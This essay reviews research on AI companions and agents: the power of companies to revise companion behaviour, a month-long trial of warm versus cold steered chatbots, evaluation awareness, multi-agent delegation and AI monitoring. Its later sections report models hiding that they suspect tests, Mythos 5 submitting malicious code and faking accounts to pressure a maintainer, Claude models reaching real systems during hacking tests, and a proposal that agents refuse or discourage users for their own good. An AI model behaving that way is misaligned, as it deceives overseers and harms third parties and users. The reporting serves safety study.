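Lange, a philosopher who also contributed to the 2024 report, thinks the problem starts before any bad update. If a friend turns dismissive, you can confront her, and she can explain herself or apologise. If an AI companion turns cold after an update, the user can complain only to the companion, although the company made the decision from outside the conversation. Lange calls the company's ability to do this "unilateral relationship revision power".

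Lange objects to combining this power with a product built to make people expect the commitment and answerability of a personal relationship, which the arrangement cannot provide. He doesn't claim that the power is wrong in itself, since novelists have it over their characters. He regards the combination as a weighty reason against such products, though other reasons can outweigh it, and he thinks it holds even if the company never releases a harmful update.

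Lange uses *Cyrano de Bergerac* to answer the objection that users know a company runs the agent. In the play, Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew this, she would have no one to hold to those words, because Christian did not write them and Cyrano is not the man she is talking to. A user who has read all the terms of service is in much the same position.

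This explains why a refund or a corporate apology would seem so irrelevant to a grieving Replika user. But a company that can change a companion can also repair it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and validate harmful ideas, and it reversed the update within days. Lange notes that his objection would not apply to a companion running on hardware its user controls, because no outsider could change it. This would also prevent outsiders from fixing its faults.

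To govern how companies use this power, Lange proposes advance notice of updates that alter a companion's personality, a period in which users can opt out, independent review, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. These proposals are much more specific than the duties in the comment. The notice period would need an exception for urgent safety fixes. Without one, OpenAI would have had to keep the flattering version running until the period ended.

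### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Much of this argument rests on anecdotes from people who were already attached. In December 2025, four months after the comment, a team also led by Hannah Rose Kirk published much better evidence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The team randomly assigned people to chatbots with different levels of relationship-seeking behaviour.

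Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and altered it with a *steering vector*, a learned list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. If *h* is the activity at one layer and *v* is the vector, the altered model uses *h* + λ*v*. At λ = +1 the chatbot was warmest. It joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user as a person. At λ = −1 it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 it was unaltered. The trials also used λ = −0.5 and +0.5. Users can get a model to ignore an instruction such as "be friendly", but in the team's tests, steered models kept their manner when simulated users asked them to change it.

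In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up, 1,996 completed at least one session, and 1,820 finished. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

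The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the main trial. Most scores run from 0 to 100, but the health scores are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another.

| Outcome | Warm compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, whole month | No clear difference (0.2 points) |
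| Feeling understood by the AI | 10 points higher |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health | No difference (0.00 SD; 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | No clear difference (0.04 SD; −0.02 to 0.10) |

The engagement result is the strongest support for the comment. People gradually came to like the warm chatbots less and the cold ones more, so a test on the first day greatly overstated how much they would prefer warmth by the twentieth. Developers often collect preferences from single conversations, when this bias is largest. This is more or less the problem with short-term preference satisfaction that Gabriel and colleagues warned about.

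Attachment, by contrast, grew: sadness at the end of the week rose over the month, and rose faster with warm chatbots, although most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, and in 23% of participants liking fell as wanting rose. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when the comparison was between a warm chatbot that discussed personal matters and a cold one that debated policy. This pattern is some way short of addiction, because the "wanting" score is a single question about sadness, and people counted if their liking merely trended down and their wanting trended up.

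Kirk and colleagues measured health before and after the month with standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. The interval for emotional health is narrow enough that a benefit or harm larger than about 0.05 standard deviations (SD) is unlikely. People who discussed personal matters ended up slightly worse off than people who debated policy, by 0.06 SD. Judging by a non-randomised comparison with the single-session trial, this seems to be because the policy group improved rather than because the personal group got worse.

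The "no benefit" finding comes from a randomised comparison of a warm chatbot with a cold one, so it can't show whether having a companion is better than having none. The participants were ordinary adults, paid to chat for a few minutes a day with a chatbot they hadn't chosen. Someone who seeks out a companion and talks to it all evening might react quite differently, for better or worse.

The trials also cannot test the comment's claim about agents, because the chatbot only talked and could not buy a present or attend a graduation. The results give little support to what the comment says about memory. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but this mostly made no difference, apart from small effects such as making it seem a little more like a friend. Four weeks may be too short for larger effects to appear. Turning up the steering vector for warmth also made the model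 more sycophantic, so some of the attachment may have come from flattery.

Engagement and attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting, λ = 0.5, and the warmest chatbot put people off. This should worry makers of ordinary assistants, because when Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the median 2025 model came out at about 0.28, already well on the warm side. A third of their participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, so rules written only for companion apps would miss most of this use.

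### Who decides what is good for the user?

An adult who enjoys a flattering companion may well resent a company that makes it less agreeable for her own good. Gabriel and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2024. They wanted users and assistants to make decisions together, much as a doctor contributes medical knowledge and a patient contributes her own values. They suggested gentle reminders for adults after long sessions and firm time limits that parents could set for children.

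Two of the comment's authors have since supported a more interventionist approach. In *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should hold its user to basic norms, including norms of self-care. It could do this by becoming more distant, refusing a request, or discouraging the user from going ahead. They concede that discouragement is the more paternalistic option, and they don't settle how to weigh it against the user's autonomy.

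Lange and colleagues suggest that if a user shows signs of unhealthy attachment, the agent might adopt a more neutral, less conversational tone. To that user, it could feel like a repeat of the Replika update, with a companion going cold because she had grown close to it. Lange and colleagues do recommend soft transitions and brief explanations. It would be better still to let people set limits at the start, such as a reminder after an hour, so that the agent is enforcing the user's own decision. She could loosen the limit later, when she is more attached, but a day's delay before the change took effect would give her time to reconsider.

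Some studies also suggest that companions help some people. Kirk and colleagues cite studies reporting reduced loneliness and, among students, help with suicidal thoughts. Lange mentions research in which users of companion chatbots described social benefits while non-users predicted harm. This evidence is weaker than a trial because people who choose a companion and then report on it are not a random sample. But it is compatible with the trials, since a companion could greatly help someone with nobody to talk to even if it did nothing for the average adult. In that case, a blanket rule against close attachment would hurt the people who gain most.

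The trials suggest a compromise in which chatbots are cooler by default and users can turn up the warmth. Cold chatbots were about as helpful as warm ones, and by the fourth week they were nearly as engaging, so most users would lose little. The drawback for the company would come in the first session, when the gap in engagement is widest and new customers are deciding whether to come back.

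## The three steps the comment asks for, and how far they have been taken

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* ends with three recommendations: better testing of AI systems, ways to verify and limit what agents do, and shared rules where many agents deal with one another. The appeal of warm chatbots fades, which is a good reason to test systems for longer than a single session. Each recommendation gets one paragraph, with no deadlines, so most of the detail has to come from other work.

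### Testing agents the way people use them

Developers mostly evaluate models with static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A benchmark can show that an assistant knows a shop's refund policy, but not what it will do when an angry customer forwards a doctored receipt. Gabriel and colleagues therefore want developers to test agents in safety sandboxes and attack them there with malicious inputs. They also want long-term studies of people who use agents, including randomised trials.

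In the 2024 report, Gabriel and colleagues had called the underlying problem an "evaluation gap". They divided evaluation into three layers: what the system can do, what happens to a person who uses it, and what happens to society when many people do. Developers routinely tested the first layer but seldom studied the other two. For misinformation, a tester could count an assistant's false statements, find out how many users believe them, or track how far they spread as more people adopt the assistant. An assistant that is rarely wrong but very persuasive would do well on the first test and might still mislead many people.

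The gap exists partly because a study of users needs participants, an interface and an ethics review. The 2024 report suggested that the user-testing teams most makers of consumer products already have could run these studies. For some concerns, such as manipulation, adequate tests were limited or missing, partly because the concerns are so hard to define in measurable terms.

The gap has narrowed since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and tested models' hacking abilities in simulated networks. The month-long trials by Kirk and colleagues are close to what the comment asked for, except that their chatbot could only talk. Effects on society remain the hardest to test, because no developer can give agents to only half a country.

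### Models that notice the test

Even in realistic tests, models often suspect they are being tested, a weakness the comment doesn't mention. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it thinks nobody is testing it and in 0.5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will measure a rate of 0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 5%, or about 0.7%. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, it will misbehave in 5% of cases, about seven times the measured rate.

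A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic therefore uses a stricter measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge scores whether the model both treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of audit transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

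Testers also can't rely on models to say when they suspect a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11%.

The usual fear is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, gave some support for this in a talk. Covert harmful behaviour went up when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and went down when they added it (Hobbhahn 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*).

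But in the Mythos 5 incident of July 2026, the model's belief that its situation was artificial seems to have made things worse. In the most serious run of AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

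Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. That seems right, because an agent that attacks targets it believes are fake will also attack a real one if it mistakes it for a fake.

Sometimes the testers make the mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Testers need to check that a sandbox is closed before relying on it for safety.

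Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings so that they can detect an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested and counter it during the test. This could work much like the steering vectors that Kirk and colleagues used to adjust a chatbot's warmth, and testers have already used steering on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But developers decide who gets such access. Monitoring after release, which the 2024 report also recommended, avoids part of the problem because a model doing ordinary work has less reason to suspect a test.

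### When one agent hires another

The comment's second recommendation is that people's ability to understand and verify agents should keep pace with what agents can do. At a minimum, Gabriel and colleagues want secure permission systems and gradual release. These are easier to picture with one agent and one user than when an agent passes work to a second agent run by a company the user has never heard of.

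*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) offers a detailed plan for this. All three authors work at Google DeepMind, and Franklin belongs to HEART, Gabriel's group. Their plan might apply, for example, when a woman called Amira asks her assistant to arrange a three-day work trip to Lisbon, and the assistant is about to delegate the hotel search to a specialist booking agent.

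The assistant first has to turn the job into something it can check. For example, "a nice hotel" is too vague, so it could become "a refundable room within a kilometre of the office, for three nights, at no more than £400". Tomašev and colleagues call this *contract-first decomposition*. If nobody can verify a piece of work, the assistant should break it down further before delegating it.

Next, the assistant gives the booking agent some of its authority. The assistant can read Amira's email, see her calendar and use her card, but it passes on only what the hotel search requires, perhaps the travel dates and permission to spend £400 on a room. If the booking agent delegates part of the job, it can narrow those permissions but not widen them. Criminals who take over the booking agent can see the travel dates and spend up to £400, but they can't read Amira's email.

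Amira can't realistically supervise the booking agent, so her assistant does it for her. In a longer chain, each agent checks the one it hired and signs a statement of what it found, and these statements go back up the chain with the finished work. The signatures let people trace who vouched for what, but they don't prove that the work is good.

Accountability follows the same route. If the booking agent reserves the wrong week, Amira's claim is against the assistant, which is liable for its subcontractor's mistake. The assistant then has its own claim against the booking agent. Tomašev and colleagues also want "liability firebreaks" in long chains, which are set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. For example, if only non-refundable rooms are left, the assistant might have to either cover Amira against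 a mistake or check with her before booking.

An agent has no money of its own, so in practice "the assistant" has to mean the company that runs it, or a bond or insurance policy. Tomašev and colleagues propose bonds. In their sample bid, an agent offers to do a job for about $5 and stakes 50 cents. If losing the stake were the only penalty, skipping a 10-cent safety check would be profitable whenever the chance of detection was below 20%. A cheating agent might also lose its fee and its reputation, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can inflate their reputations by taking only easy jobs.

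Like other check-ins, a firebreak can let a company pass the risk to the user, since asking for approval is cheaper than accepting liability. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control is there only to take the blame. Amira would be in one if she had to approve an unfamiliar hotel at the end of a long day. A law that made the company bear such losses by default would protect her better than another approval screen.

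Parts of this system already exist. Tomašev and colleagues compared their plan with four protocols, which are shared technical rules for connecting agents to tools, shops and one another. Anthropic introduced one of them, MCP, and Google introduced the other three.

| Protocol | What agents can do with it | What it lacked in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP (Model Context Protocol) | Use outside tools and data | Fine-grained permissions, and any treatment of liability or reputation |
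| A2A (Agent2Agent) | Find other agents and hand them tasks | A check on work that an agent marks as completed |
| AP2 (for payments) | Spend money within a signed limit | A way to hold payment until someone verifies the work, or to claw it back |
| UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol) | Find products, check out and pay | Support for tasks that aren't purchases |

In other words, agents could find and pay one another before they had a standard way to prove that they had done the work.

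### An economy that nobody designed

The comment's third recommendation is about what happens when millions of agents make such deals at once. Some people at Google think AI as a whole is heading this way. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model.

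*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Gabriel co-authored, came out a month after the comment. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, not for a test environment. People may design such an economy, or it may emerge by accident. It can also be more or less *permeable*, depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other.

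Agents might buy computing time from one another with special credits, which a bug then makes worthless. If the credits convert freely into pounds, people can lose their savings. If nobody can exchange them for pounds, most of the damage stays among the agents, although their users may have to wait for their work.

A sealed economy would be useless, because Amira needs a real hotel room. But Tomašev and colleagues think the world is drifting towards the other extreme, an accidental and highly permeable economy in which failures spread faster than people can react. Their precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs probably set off a sudden market collapse. No single company can fix this, because permeability depends on what everyone does, and a firm that isolates its agents may lose customers to firms that don't.

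Even a stable agent economy could be unfair. Early studies suggest that more capable agents negotiate better deals, so people who can afford a better agent may pay less for hotel rooms. One remedy would be to give every user the same budget of virtual currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought a division was fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Tomašev and colleagues concede that better agents might still bid more cleverly.

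### Monitors, incident reports and certificates

Gabriel and colleagues list measures that could help, including technical standards, agents that monitor other agents, industry-wide incident reporting and safety certification before deployment. Standards are the furthest along, thanks to protocols such as MCP and A2A. But standards also make failures harder to contain, because they can spread through the same connections that let agents trade.

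For monitoring, Tomašev and colleagues propose AI overseers that flag suspicious activity, automated systems that can freeze a transaction, and human experts for the hardest cases. If the overseers watched ten million trades a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would raise 10,000 false alarms daily, and machines would have to settle nearly all of them.

Anthropic has already used AI to check on AI at a large scale. It first had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, and they found three of the four break-ins. The fourth was in one of the transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which was more than people could have read. The review turned up nothing else as serious, but Claude may share the blind spots of the Claude models it was checking. *Intelligent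 AI Delegation* warns of this kind of dependence on a few models, which it calls "cognitive monoculture". Anthropic noticed the gap in its first search while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, which is a good argument for outside checks.

The fake accounts in the Mythos 5 incident point to another problem for monitors, which is that a single agent can pretend to be many. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. In a market of agents, one operator could use it to rig an auction or fake a good reputation. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests requiring proof, for some purposes, that each account has a unique human behind it. That would make it harder to create many fake accounts, but it would also reduce privacy somewhat.

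Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary reports. AISI published its account of the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic notified the parties affected by its four break-ins. Both deserve credit, but a less scrupulous organisation could have kept quiet. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. It defines these mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an attempted attack that harmed nobody would probably not count. The EU's AI Act similarly requires reports of "serious incidents", which it also defines by the harm they cause. Both laws largely leave out near misses, although other developers could learn a great deal from them.

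In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google did not, even though four people with posts there had called in Nature for this kind of sharing.

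The Paris Call also promises outside testing "where appropriate", which is much weaker than certification before deployment. Certification would be difficult even if everyone wanted it. A certificate means little if the model detected that it was being tested, and an agent's risks depend on tools and permissions that its user can change afterwards. A useful certificate would cover one setup and expire when the developer updated the model.

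### How much can company ethicists change?

All three steps would take companies time or money. In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues warned that economic incentives could lead developers to over-optimise assistants for short-term preferences to "create a winning product". Critics can reasonably ask whether ethicists employed by a company can do anything about this.

In *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, Baird (2026) profiled Gabriel for the Guardian. According to The Next Web's summary, *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, the profile's central question is why a company like Google DeepMind needs a philosopher. Gabriel's job was to anticipate the ethical consequences of a technology that his engineering colleagues were racing to build.

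Four large technology companies, including Microsoft, planned to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese article about Gabriel's work. The article also reports that Google agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, although DeepMind had made a ban on military use a condition of its 2014 sale to Google. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, admits that fierce commercial competition has led away from the more careful path he originally planned.

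Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, tried to stop the military deal from inside the company. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior management insisted Google wouldn't give in, that nobody evaluated a framework he had proposed, and that Google then quietly signed. This is the account of one participant whose effort failed, but it suggests that staff objections may count for little once a deal matters enough.

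Ethicists seem to have more influence over how models behave. Huxiu reports that Gabriel's work on sycophancy as social reward hacking has affected how Google trains its Gemini models, and that DeepMind uses the four-party account of alignment internally to assess model behaviour. If so, the work has probably done more good than it could have as philosophy alone, since even a small reduction in flattery matters in a product with so many users.

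Outsiders cannot easily tell how large the effect was. Google could help by publishing Gemini's sycophancy scores from before and after the change. Flattery is also a fairly easy case, because it can embarrass a company, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw an update in 2025. Adopting a less warm default tone that put off some new customers would be a better test of the ethicists' influence.

According to Huxiu, Gabriel used to oppose excessive humanlike design in AI but later accepted that users are entitled to choose which risks to take. This change follows from the respect for autonomy that he and his colleagues defend, though a critic might also call it a concession to the market.

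The military deal is a much harder case. An engineer can use the four-party account to argue that a model exploits its users, but neither the engineer nor the philosopher chooses the company's customers. This is a strong reason to involve policymakers, as the comment does. Tomašev and colleagues call for "safety floors", mandatory checks that no one may skip to save time or money. If such a floor applies to every company in a market, a careful company won't lose business by respecting it. Competition between countries is harder to address, because no regulator has authority over both the United States and China, and neither signed the Paris Call.
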